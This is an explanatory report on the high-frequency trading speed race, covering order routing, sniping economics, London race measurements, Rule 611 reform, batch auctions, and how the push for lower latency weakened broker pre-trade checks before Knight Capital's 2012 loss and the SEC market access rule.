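# The speed race in algorithmic trading, Knight Capital's 2012 failure and market access controls

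## How an order reaches a US stock exchange

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell securities, setting the price, size and timing of orders without a person approving each one. High-frequency trading is a fast form of algorithmic trading whose profit depends on large numbers of short-lived orders and on very low latency, the delay between a market event and the arrival of a firm's responding order at the exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these markets in the United States. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) includes an estimate that high-frequency trading made up more than half of US share volume. By then, orders already travelled in milliseconds or even microseconds (millionths of a second).

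In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Less than two years later, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unintended orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both the rule and the failure concern the path an order takes from the customer to the exchange.

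### From the customer to the router

Suppose a fund wants to buy 1,000 shares of a stock trading at around $10 and will pay no more than $10.03 a share. It gives the order to a broker-dealer, a registered firm that trades securities for customers, for itself, or both. The order enters through the broker-dealer's customer interface and passes to an order management system, which records who ordered what, the limit price, and how many shares remain to be bought.

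The broker-dealer may then fill the order itself. Knight's system for doing this came before the software that sent orders to the market, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settled case against the firm. Much US trading happens off exchanges. Some of it happens at wholesalers, dealers that seek out orders from retail investors' brokers and trade against them from their own accounts. Some happens on alternative trading systems, which match buyers with sellers much as exchanges do but are registered differently. In January 2026, off-exchange trading made up 51.9% of the volume in Nasdaq-listed stocks and 47% in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange, according to the SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026).

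An order bound for an exchange goes next to the order router, software that decides where to send it and how to split it. Traders call the customer's original order the parent order and the pieces child orders. Knight's router, SMARS, received parent orders from other parts of the firm's platform and sent one or more child orders for each, depending on how many shares were available at each venue.

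Routers split orders because the United States has many stock exchanges. The SEC counted 17 in operation in June 2026 and three more approved to open. In 2005 there were eight, not counting Nasdaq, which became an exchange a year later. Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, the set of SEC rules that ties these venues into one national market, forbids a venue in most cases to execute an order at a worse price than the best one displayed at another exchange. For example, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, if one exchange shows shares for sale at $29.99, a second exchange cannot sell at $30.00 without first routing an order to take the cheaper shares. Rule 611 still applies, but the SEC proposed in June 2026 to abolish it, and Lyudvig wrote that October in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) that changes to Regulation NMS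 could come in early 2027.

Suppose Exchange Y shows 200 shares for sale at $10.01, Exchange Z shows 300 at $10.02 and Exchange X shows 500 at $10.02. The router sends a child order to each. If all three succeed, the fund has its 1,000 shares for $10,018. As the exchanges report their executions, the broker-dealer's software subtracts each one from the parent order, and the router has to stop sending child orders once nothing remains. Knight's loss came from a server that kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

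Rule 611 ranks prices across exchanges but not arrival times. A seller who has waited an hour at $10.02 on Exchange X has no priority over one who joined Exchange Z a second ago at the same price, so the router can choose either. The rule also protects only the best price on each exchange. According to WilmerHale, large investors complain that having to trade with small quotes spread across many venues can reveal that a large order is coming. Anyone who sees 200 shares trade at Exchange Y may guess that the same buyer is about to arrive at Exchange X, and may get there first.

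### Inside the order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock. The book lists waiting buy and sell orders, ranked by price and then by arrival time. Here is an invented order book for Exchange X just before the fund's child order arrives.

| Order | Side | Price | Shares | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sell | $10.03 | 600 | 9:44:40 |
| B | Sell | $10.02 | 400 | 9:45:02 |
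| C | Sell | $10.02 | 100 | 9:44:58 |
| D | Buy | $10.00 | 300 | 9:45:01 |
| E | Buy | $10.00 | 200 | 9:45:03 |
| F | Buy | $9.99 | 500 | 9:44:50 |

The ranking follows price-time priority. Under Nasdaq's rules, the order with the better price always trades first, so an order to buy at $10.00 stands ahead of one at $9.99. Among displayed orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Traders may also hide an order from public view, but hidden orders trade after displayed ones at the same price, even if the hidden orders arrived earlier.

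The fund's child order to buy 500 shares at $10.02 is therefore filled first with the 100 shares in order C, then with all 400 in order B. Order A is the oldest sell order, but it doesn't trade because its price is worse.

Now suppose another firm's order to buy 300 shares at $10.02 arrives a few microseconds before the fund's. It takes all of C and 200 shares from B. The fund gets the 200 shares left at that price and still needs 300. Its router can leave an order in the book to buy them at $10.02 and wait for a seller, or it can buy them from order A at $10.03. Buying from A costs the fund an extra three dollars, which is trivial for a fund. But arrival time alone determined which buyer paid it, and the same thing can happen on any order in any stock.

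Arrival time matters more because of the size of the minimum price step, which is one cent for most stocks. A buyer who wants to get ahead of orders D and E cannot bid a tenth of a cent more. The buyer must bid a full cent more or wait behind them, since the earliest order at $10.00 is first in line. The SEC has approved a half-cent step for some stocks, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) reports that the regulator has delayed its start from November 2026 to November 2027.

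Members of an exchange send their orders in a fixed electronic format. One of Nasdaq's formats, OUCH, carries orders to the exchange and status reports back to members, according to a Nasdaq filing (2025). The exchange executes an order if it finds a match and otherwise adds it to the order book.

### The spread and the market maker

In the book above, the highest price any buyer offers (the best bid) is $10.00, and the lowest price any seller will accept (the best offer) is $10.02. The two-cent gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Someone who bought 100 shares and immediately sold them would lose $2 to the spread.

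Traders called market makers try to earn that $2 by keeping a buy order and a sell order in the book at the same time. Orders D and C might both belong to one market maker. If an impatient seller sells it 100 shares through D, and an impatient buyer then buys the 100 shares offered in C, the market maker has bought at $10.00 and sold at $10.02. The other two traders have paid to avoid waiting for someone who wanted the opposite trade.

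The market maker risks a price change while its orders are in the book. If news makes the stock worth $10.10 and order C is still in the book at $10.02, the first buyer to reach it gains eight cents a share at the market maker's expense. To avoid that loss, the market maker has to cancel the order before the buyer reaches it, and much of the profit from speed comes from winning this race.

Specialists on the exchange floor and dealers off it used to revise their quotes by hand as news came in and as the number of shares they held rose or fell. Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money, have overtaken them by using automated systems to read market data and execute trades.

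### Whose identifier the order carries

The fund had to go through a broker-dealer because US regulation allows only broker-dealers to be members of an exchange. The SEC noted this rule in its January 2010 proposal, which has the same title as the final release. Market access, the ability to send orders directly to an exchange or an alternative trading system, therefore starts with broker-dealers. Exchanges identify a member's orders by a code called the market participant identifier.

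A customer that wants to trade electronically at its own pace can use an exchange member's identifier. Exchange rules have allowed this for such customers, called "sponsored participants", as long as a member takes responsibility for their trading. That member, a broker-dealer, is legally responsible for everything that happens under its identifier, whoever wrote the order.

The arrangement benefited both sides. The customer got lower latency, kept its trading strategy to itself and paid less in commissions and fees. The broker-dealer got trading volume, which saved it money because exchanges gave discounts to members that traded more. A member could qualify for a larger discount by pooling the orders of many customers under one identifier.

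Customers could use a broker-dealer's identifier in three ways, which differ in what stands between the customer's computer and the exchange.

Despite its name, direct market access is the least direct route to the exchange. The customer's orders first pass through the broker-dealer's own trading systems, so the broker-dealer sees each order in time to stop it.

With sponsored access, a customer's orders bypass the broker-dealer's systems and go straight to the exchange, in some cases with the help of a service bureau or another technology company. The orders still carry the broker-dealer's identifier. Software outside the broker-dealer's systems can check each order against limits the broker-dealer has set and reject those that fail.

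Naked access, or unfiltered access, is sponsored access in which the broker-dealer does not check orders before they reach the exchange. Some broker-dealers relied only on their customers' assurances that the customers had their own controls. The SEC warned that such a broker-dealer could be unaware of the trading under its own identifier and unable to control it.

It is hard to say how common naked access was. The consultancy Aite Group put it at 38% of average daily US share volume in late 2009. Lime Brokerage, a broker, gave a range of 10% to 38% in a letter to the SEC supporting tighter rules. The SEC cited both estimates, taking Aite's from a newspaper. The wide range suggests that nobody had a good count, but even 10% is a large share of trading to leave unchecked.

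Automated programs could already place 1,000 orders a second. The SEC calculated that if one malfunctioned and repeated an order for 300 shares at $20 for two minutes before anyone noticed, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Recorded losses were far smaller, but they fell on the broker that provided access to the market. Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million in 2009 after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange had sent Southwest alerts during the day, but the trading continued until the day ended.

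The market access rule ended naked access by requiring automated checks before an order enters the market. WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty*, a guide to the rule, notes that the SEC deliberately defined market access to also include a broker-dealer's trading for its own account and its ordinary business for customers. The rule therefore covered Knight's orders on the day of its loss, even though they came from Knight's own router and did not involve naked access.

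### The order of events

The SEC wrote the market access rule before Knight's loss. Many retellings wrongly describe the rule as a response to Knight, and so present the firm's failure to comply with it as a gap in the law.

Broker-dealers did not have to comply with all of the rule at first. In the spring of 2011, trade associations told the SEC that many broker-dealers had no controls that could reject orders over a preset credit or capital limit, and that such controls were complex to build. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) gave them until 30 November of that year to put those controls in place and to meet all of the rule's requirements for bonds and other fixed-income securities. The full rule was therefore in force eight months before Knight's 2012 failure.

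- January 2010: the SEC proposes the market access rule.
- 6 May 2010: US markets fall more than 5% in a matter of minutes and soon recover, in what became known as the flash crash.
- 3 November 2010: the SEC adopts the rule.
- 14 July 2011: broker-dealers have to comply with most of it.
- 30 November 2011: the deferred duties take hold.
- 1 August 2012: Knight's router fails, and the firm loses more than $460 million.
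- 16 October 2013: Knight agrees to pay a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

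## Why trading firms pay to be microseconds faster

When new public information makes a market maker's quote out of date, other firms race to trade against it before the market maker can cancel it. Traders call this sniping, and economists also call it latency arbitrage.

### How sniping works

The market maker from the earlier example is offering 100 shares at $10.02, in a stock that everyone thinks is worth $10.01. A related futures contract jumps in price, and the stock is now worth $10.10. Six equally fast trading firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same instant.

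1. The market maker sends a message to cancel its sell order at $10.02.
2. The five other firms each send an order to buy at $10.02. They usually mark it "immediate or cancel", which tells the exchange to fill the order at once or drop it.
3. The exchange puts the six messages in a line and processes them one at a time.
4. If the cancellation is first in line, the five buyers get nothing. If a buy order is first, that firm gets 100 shares for eight cents less than they are worth, and the cancellation fails.

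Each message has the same chance of being first, so the market maker avoids the loss one time in six. Somebody can profit from news that everybody saw because the exchange handles messages one at a time.

Many events can start such a race. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) lists dozens of pairs of assets whose prices should move together, such as gold futures and a fund that holds gold. The same share on two exchanges is an even simpler pair. Firms also race to react to news releases and central bank announcements. Even when no quote is outdated, firms race to be first in the queue whenever a new price level opens, because prices move in whole cents.

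### What fixes the spread

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim published a model of this race in 2015. They made the market as favourable to market makers as they could. Everyone can see the stock's true value at all times, and a firm can always sell its shares at that value for free. Investors arrive at random to buy or sell and have no private information. Sniping still keeps the bid-ask spread above zero, even though competition ought to push it down to zero in such a market.

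The model needs only a few symbols:

- N is the number of trading firms, all equally fast. One of them quotes prices, and the other N − 1 wait to snipe.
- s is the bid-ask spread. The quoting firm buys at s/2 below the true value and sells at s/2 above it.
- λ is the average number of investors who arrive in an hour.
- μ is the average number of times in an hour that the true value jumps.
- J is the size of a jump, up or down.
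- c is what each firm pays per hour for speed technology.

A jump makes a quote worth sniping only if J is larger than s/2, and the sniper then gains J − s/2. The total at stake in an hour, which we can call L, is therefore

L = μ × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2)

Here Pr is the probability that a jump is large enough, and E is the average gain over the jumps that are.

The quoting firm earns λ × s/2 an hour from investors. It loses the race N − 1 times out of N, which costs it L × (N − 1)/N. Each sniper wins one race in N and so earns L/N. Any firm can switch from quoting to sniping or back, so the two activities have to pay the same:

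λ × s/2 − L × (N − 1)/N = L/N

Moving the sniping loss to the right-hand side gives

λ × s/2 = L

Only one spread s satisfies this condition, because a wider spread raises the left side and lowers the right. N has dropped out, and neither c nor the speed of the technology appears. The spread depends on how often investors trade, and on how often and how far the value jumps.

The number of firms follows from the cost of speed. Each firm earns L/N before it pays for its technology. As long as that is more than c, another firm can profit by joining, and the joining stops when L = N × c. Putting the two results together,

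λ × s/2 = L = N × c

Investors pay the whole prize through the spread, and the firms spend the whole prize on speed.

Suppose 90 investors an hour each trade 100 shares, and the value of a share jumps by ten cents ten times an hour. At a spread of two cents, each investor pays one cent a share, for a total of $90 an hour. Each jump leaves the quote wrong by nine cents, which is the ten-cent jump less half the spread. On 100 shares that is a prize of $9, or $90 an hour over ten jumps. The spread settles at two cents because the prizes then equal what investors pay. If speed costs each firm $15 an hour, the $90 covers the costs of six firms.

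| Per hour | Quoting firm | Each of the five snipers |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by investors | +$90 | $0 |
| Won or lost in races | −$75 | +$15 |
| Speed technology | −$15 | −$15 |
| Profit | $0 | $0 |

If the technology costs half as much, twelve firms race instead of six, and their total spending is still $90. If everyone's equipment becomes ten times faster, investors still pay two cents.

The six firms would all be better off if they gave up the technology together. Each would have the same chance of winning a race as before and would save the $15 it spends on the technology. But any one of them could then buy the technology back for $15, win every race and collect $90. A firm that gave up the technology alone would save $15 but lose the $15 it was making from races, which its rivals would share. If the firms had been earning a profit, it would lose that too. The three economists call this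 a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off.

A slow firm can also quote prices and break even. Snipers trade against its outdated quotes at every price jump, so it loses $90 an hour instead of the $75 a fast firm loses, but it pays nothing for speed. The model therefore allows a market in which slow firms post many of the quotes and fast firms snipe them.

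### Shorter openings, the same profit

To see whether real markets behave like this, Budish, Cramton and Shim compared a futures contract that trades in Chicago with SPY, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose shares trade like a stock) that trades in and around New York. Both track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their prices move almost perfectly together over a day, an hour or even a minute, but not over a few milliseconds. In 2011, the median correlation between their returns was about 0.10 over ten milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond.

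When the prices of two linked assets change, one always moves first, and until the other catches up a fast firm can buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one. The median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout those years. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility.

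Competition shortened the time a firm had to act but did not reduce the profit available, as the model predicts, even though arbitrage profits usually shrink as more people chase them. The three economists valued this one pair at about $75 million a year. That figure is a poor guide to the total, since nobody can list every pair that firms race over.

### Counting races in London

A better way to measure the total is to look at failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary market data record only orders that enter the book, trades and successful cancellations. They omit a buy order that arrives too late, so a race looks like a single trade.

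*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that includes the missing messages. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion in all. The messages covered the 350 largest listed companies. A clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network had recorded the time each message arrived.

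The study counted a race when at least two participants went for the same stock at the same price on the same side of the book, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Their messages had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. That window averaged about 200 microseconds, with a cap of 500.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for the average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies listed in London. Chance alone would produce a handful. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. About 4% of the time, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. The races in one of these stocks lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for 22% of its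 trading volume.

A typical race is worth only about £2, and in more than a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later because the price didn't move as the firm expected. The profits add up because there are so many races. Six firms won 82% of them. These firms took about 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted the quotes for only 42% of those shares, so most of the outdated quotes belonged to slower participants. This fits the version of the model in which slow firms quote and fast firms snipe.

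Aquilina and colleagues put the total prize at 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value of all trading, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. Traders actually paid a spread of just over three basis points, and the researchers calculate that eliminating sniping would cut the cost of trading by 17%. That estimate depends on how long a window counts as "the same time", and ranges from 7% to 42% for windows from 50 microseconds to three milliseconds.

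FIA EPTA, an association of 28 European trading firms, objected to an earlier version of the study in *FCA Occasional Paper "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'"* (2020). It points out that in most of the races nobody tried to cancel the quote, which it takes as a sign that the quote's owner was happy to trade. Counting only races with a cancellation attempt would remove about 70% of them and, by the association's estimate, reduce the prize for the whole UK market from £60 million a year to £13.5 million.

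But a slow firm may simply have had no time to cancel. When Aquilina and colleagues counted only races with an attempt to cancel, but allowed up to three milliseconds for it, they found about 85% as many races as in their main count. A window that long also includes some messages sent in reaction to the first trade. The lack of a cancellation is therefore weak evidence that an order's owner was content to trade, though the main count probably includes some owners who were.

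FIA EPTA's objections about the data's age and reach are stronger. In 2015, the two sides of a trade on the London Stock Exchange received private confirmations before the public report arrived. This gave them a head start and may have caused races that no longer happen, because the exchange has since changed its systems so that the public report arrives at least as early. The study's best-known figure, $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, assumes that other exchanges resemble London. The study gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion and warns that it has not adjusted for differences between markets. Its London numbers are good evidence about London in 2015, but its global figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

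### Narrower spreads and costly races

Defenders of high-frequency trading say that it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in, according to Romero's summary of the debate in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015). There is good evidence that automation had these effects. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 switch to automatic quote updates, which made algorithmic trading easier. They reported that spreads narrowed, especially in large stocks, and that quotes reflected new information better. FIA EPTA cites a fall of more than half in investors' average trading costs over ten years.

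Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading made markets cheaper. They add that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms were replacing people with computers, before the contest over microseconds began.

The two findings are compatible. Investors gained a great deal from automation, but they still pay more than they need to. One finding compares computerized trading with the floor traders and dealers it replaced, and the other compares it with the same trading on an exchange where sniping is impossible. Suppose automation cut the cost of a trade from $10 to $5. If sniping accounts for 17% of what remains, an exchange without sniping would cut the cost to about $4.15.

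Aquilina and colleagues think the cost of the speed race is too small for ordinary households to worry about when they save for retirement, but it is a real expense for a fund that trades billions. The money firms spend on speed is also a loss to society, at least in the model, because it changes only who wins the race.

### Cables, towers and chips

In 2010, Spread Networks finished a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and the New York area that cost about $300 million. It ran nearly straight, while earlier cables had followed railway lines and gone around mountains, and it cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders who worked in both markets felt they had to use it.

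The advantage didn't last. Light travels about a third more slowly through glass than through air, so firms turned to microwave signals relayed between towers. By 2013 they had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds. At the speed of light, the trip takes about eight, so firms could save only about another half a millisecond on that route.

Firms then competed to save time at each end of the line. They pay to keep their servers in the exchange's own data centre, an arrangement called co-location. A signal takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, which is as long as the winning margin in many London races, so a firm a few streets away would often lose. Firms also buy the exchanges' own data feeds, which are faster than the public one, and rent land and rooftops next to the exchanges for their antennas. Some have built their trading logic into chips instead of running it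 as software. In the 2015 London data, the fastest firms took 29 microseconds to respond to an update from the exchange.

Speed between continents still matters. Firms have used undersea cables, and Aquilina and colleagues mention an April 2021 report of dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. By 2023 Budish was describing a race measured in microseconds and even nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so even the length of a cable inside the building matters. Firms still had an incentive to get faster in 2026, because US exchanges continued to rank orders by price and then by time of arrival.

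### How Rule 611 multiplied the venues

Each additional exchange gives firms another place to compete on speed. When a large buyer takes the cheapest shares on one exchange, the quotes on all the others may briefly be out of date.

Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, made it easier to open a new exchange and get business. A best bid or offer that its Rule 611 protects is called a "protected quotation". Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), a law firm's client note, explains that a new exchange can in effect oblige the rest of the market to connect to it by displaying a protected quotation, even if hardly anyone trades there. Exchanges also share the revenue from the public data feed, half of it based on their quotes, so an exchange that displays many prices can earn money with little trading.

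On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 611 and also Rule 610(e), which requires exchanges to discourage their members from displaying a bid that equals or exceeds another exchange's offer. The SEC argues that the rules have encouraged too many exchanges and needlessly complicated order types, and that brokers' software can now find the best price without a rule requiring it. Brokers would still owe their customers "best execution", a duty to take reasonable care to get them good terms. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, voted against Regulation NMS as a commissioner in 2005, according to Morrison Foerster, and Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* quotes him calling Rule 611 "a grave misstep". The proposal would also adjust the market access rule, which refers to protected quotations.

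Sidley doubts that repeal would reduce the number of venues much. The rule's requirements helped create the connections that the SEC cites as proof that the rule is unnecessary. A broker that disconnects from a small exchange may still have to pay another broker to reach it to meet its duty of best execution.

The public had until 17 August to comment. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reported on 23 October that a senior SEC official expected Rule 611 to end in the first quarter of 2027.

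Repealing Rule 611 might reduce the number of places to race, but it wouldn't stop the racing. London had a race a minute in its biggest stocks without being subject to the rule, and the race to trade between Chicago futures and New York funds doesn't depend on competition among stock exchanges. Repeal could matter more if, as the SEC expects, it weakens exchanges' incentive to rank orders by price and time, because that ranking makes it valuable to be a microsecond faster.

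### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and then match them all at once at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker has 100 shares on offer at $10.02 when the value jumps to $10.10. If the news comes 40 milliseconds into the 100-millisecond interval, the market maker has another 60 to cancel, which is plenty even for a slow firm. Speed helps a sniper only if the news comes at the very end. A firm with a lead of 100 microseconds could use it in one interval out of a thousand, and even then it would have to outbid other fast firms in the same auction. If one bids $10.05, another can bid $10.06, and so on until little of the eight cents is left, so the market maker sells at close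 to $10.10 and loses almost nothing.

Investors would have to wait up to a tenth of a second for a trade. That seems a small drawback, but an auction on one market would still have to work alongside other markets that trade continuously.

Other remedies could do harm. Jones (2013), in *What do we know about high frequency trading*, prefers to rely on competition. He argues that a tax on messages may make prices more volatile and trading more expensive, and that forcing traders to leave orders in the book for a minimum time would severely discourage them from quoting. The model supports the second point, since a market maker that isn't allowed to cancel will lose every race.

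Competition between exchanges had not produced batch auctions by early 2019. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) reports that all 13 US stock exchanges then used continuous order books. One likely reason is that exchanges sell co-location and fast data feeds, which would be worth much less if microseconds stopped mattering. Aquilina and colleagues note that firms and others who profit from the race have a strong incentive to keep things as they are.

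Speed bumps, which are short deliberate delays, have gained more acceptance. The Investors' Exchange (IEX) became a US stock exchange in 2016 with a delay of 350 microseconds on incoming orders. But a delay that applies equally to buy orders and cancellations doesn't change their sequence, so it can't protect an ordinary quote from a sniper. IEX's delay protects a special type of order whose price the exchange updates without delay when prices move elsewhere.

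A speed bump that delays only orders that trade against existing quotes would give every market maker time to cancel. Cboe EDGA, another US exchange, proposed one in 2019. Critics feared that market makers would use the extra time to back away from their advertised prices, and the SEC rejected the proposal in 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the plan would treat traders fairly.

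## How the race removed people and checks from the order path

A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button after seeing a light come on, and longer if the decision needs any thought. The typical price gap between the Chicago futures contract and the New York fund that Budish, Cramton and Shim studied lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005, about half that time, and only 7 milliseconds by 2011. Firms trying to profit from such gaps had to let software decide when to trade. Some of them then cut back the software checks on their orders because the checks added delay.

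### From typing orders to watching programs

Until the early 2000s, most US exchange trading was done by telephone and on paper. A customer phoned in an order, someone wrote it down, and others executed, confirmed and settled it. Each of these people saw the order, knew roughly where the market was trading, and could ask whether someone had made a mistake, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012).

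Brokers then gave customers screens for typing an order and sending it with a click. The trader still chose the stock, the price, the size and the moment, but a typing error could now reach the market before a second person saw it. In 2002, a trader at the investment bank Bear Stearns entered an order to sell $4 billion of stock instead of $4 million, and more than $600 million changed hands before anyone noticed, according to the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010). In a 2005 case cited in the SEC's January 2010 proposal, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for one yen each.

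Typing an order takes several seconds. That hardly matters to an investor who plans to hold a stock for years, but a trader who has to type will miss any opportunity that lasts a tenth of a second.

A program can save most of that time by watching the prices and proposing trades for the trader to approve. Approving a trade still takes at least a fifth of a second. In 2005 that was too slow to catch the typical price gap between Chicago and New York, though a quick trader could have caught some of the longer ones. By 2011 it was nearly 30 times too slow for the typical gap. Approval at that pace was also a weak safeguard, because a trader who clicks as fast as possible has no time to ask whether the trade makes sense.

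Firms then let the program send, change and cancel its own orders within limits that people had set. People still chose the strategy, wrote and tested the program, decided who could use it, and switched it on and off, but they no longer saw each order before it went out. Market makers needed this as much as snipers did. In 2015 the fastest firms in London reacted in 29 microseconds, and a person takes about 7,000 times as long.

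During the trading day, that left people to monitor the programs and stop them if something went wrong. For *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012), Clark and her colleague Rajeev Ranjan interviewed one broker that had automated even part of this job. When a customer broke a risk limit, the broker's software prepared an order to sell off the customer's positions and held it briefly so that staff could stop it. If nobody did, the sale went ahead without anyone having to approve it.

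Monitoring takes far longer than pressing a button, because the person has to notice the problem and work out what it is. The Chicago Fed describes a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realize it was insolvent. In 2009, an exchange failed to acknowledge orders for almost two minutes, and one customer's program sent it 999,000 orders in that time, more than 8,000 a second. Exchange staff spotted the problem and phoned the customer, which asked them to delete the orders.

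### What a check costs in a race

A pre-trade control reads an order, looks up the limits that apply to it, and passes the order on or rejects it. To check a customer's total exposure, it also has to add up the customer's other orders. In London, the winner of a race usually beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds, so the delay from even a quick check could change who won.

Some orders reached exchanges through naked access, with no check by the broker. In January 2010, after talking to people in the industry, the SEC estimated that controls would delay these orders by roughly 200 to 500 microseconds. A firm with that delay would lose nearly every race against an otherwise equally fast firm without it. The SEC thought the benefits of the checks justified the delay.

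Customers whose orders passed through a broker's own trading systems waited longer still. Aite Group put the average latency of a typical direct market access connection at four to eight milliseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *Aite*. If the SEC was right about the checks, most of that delay must have come from the longer route. But the whole difference mattered to a customer choosing between the two kinds of access, and it was about as long as the typical price gap between Chicago and New York lasted in 2011.

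The checks soon became much faster. On the day the SEC adopted the market access rule, Lime Brokerage (2010) advertised a full set of pre-trade controls that added less than 10 microseconds. A-Team Insight reported that Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Nomura claimed theirs added only two or three. These figures come from the firms selling the controls, but even the slowest is a twentieth of the SEC's lowest estimate. Brokers had little reason to speed up their checks as long as customers could go elsewhere and trade without any.

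Faster checks reduced the advantage of skipping them, but many races are still won by ten microseconds. A check stops being a disadvantage only when all competitors face an equally slow one. An exchange can arrange this by checking all orders just before they enter its order book, which delays everyone trading there equally. Brokers' checks differ in speed, so brokers compete to offer faster ones. On its *Trade Execution* page, Lime asks potential customers whether their broker takes too long over the mandatory check and promises one that takes "single-digit microseconds".

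Firms could also save time by running the checks on the same computer as the trading program. FTEN (2010), a company that sold risk controls, told the SEC that this saved "mere microseconds" and was dangerous. If the computer failed, the check would fail too, and a runaway program could use so much of the processor that the check could not run. FTEN had a commercial interest in independent controls, but its engineering point is sound, because a check is most useful when the trading program has gone wrong.

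Apart from speed, one objection to checks was that pre-trade filters can stop many legitimate orders when firms apply them to certain high-frequency strategies, as Global Trading's *Land of Sponsored Access* notes.

### How brokers came to sell naked access

Since a check took time, a broker could attract fast customers by leaving it out. Joseph Mecane, an executive at the company that owned the New York Stock Exchange, said he could see why customers wanted naked access and why brokers wanted to keep providing it, though it added risk to the system. He told Reuters that having no risk management procedures gave a speed advantage (interview carried in International Business Times' *Naked access trading practice breeds anxiety*).

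Aite estimated that naked access grew from 9% of US share volume in 2005 to 38% in 2009, according to a Reuters report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *"Naked Access" now 38% of U.S. Trading* (2009). This fourfold rise suggests growing demand, if Aite counted the same way in both years. Aite put all sponsored access at 50% of volume, which would mean that about three-quarters of it went unchecked. The low estimate of 10% came from Fortis Clearing, another firm in the business. Lime Brokerage (2010) told the SEC that naked access probably made up a much larger share of orders than of trades, since high-frequency firms cancel well over 90% of their orders.

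Some brokers refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC feared that competition could force them to give in, and asked whether brokers might start a "race to the bottom" by charging low prices and skimping on controls. One broker that Clark and Ranjan interviewed had already lost customers to rivals that offered naked access or "light" access, with fewer checks. After the SEC announced its ban, a broker gained customers who had had naked access elsewhere. The pressure did not affect all brokers equally, as two others said the rule had made no difference to them.

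Apart from speed, customers had a financial reason to use another firm's access. Exchanges rewarded high volume, in part by paying high-volume members more per share for adding orders that others traded against. In March 2010, according to Lime Brokerage, Nasdaq paid 0.295 cents a share to members that added more than 95 million shares a day and 0.2 cents to those that added fewer than 20 million. A firm that added 10 million shares a day would have received $20,000 each day on its own. Under a large broker's identifier, the same shares would have earned $29,500, which the firm and the broker would have split.

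Some firms that traded under a broker's identifier for the rebate also had a reason to want the broker to skip its checks. A smaller broker-dealer that used a larger one's access might already have checked its customers' orders, and a second check would delay them again. Lime warned that such a firm would have to accept the delay or join the exchange itself and lose the better rate.

### What firms told the Chicago Fed

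Clark and her colleagues interviewed more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses and technology vendors about their controls. Some worked in futures or options as well as shares. The brokers spoke after the SEC had announced the market access rule but before they had to comply with it.

Most of the trading firms that built their own systems told the Chicago Fed that they applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others to reduce latency. This is the most direct evidence that the race weakened controls. The interviews were anonymous, and firms had little reason to invent an answer that made them look careless.

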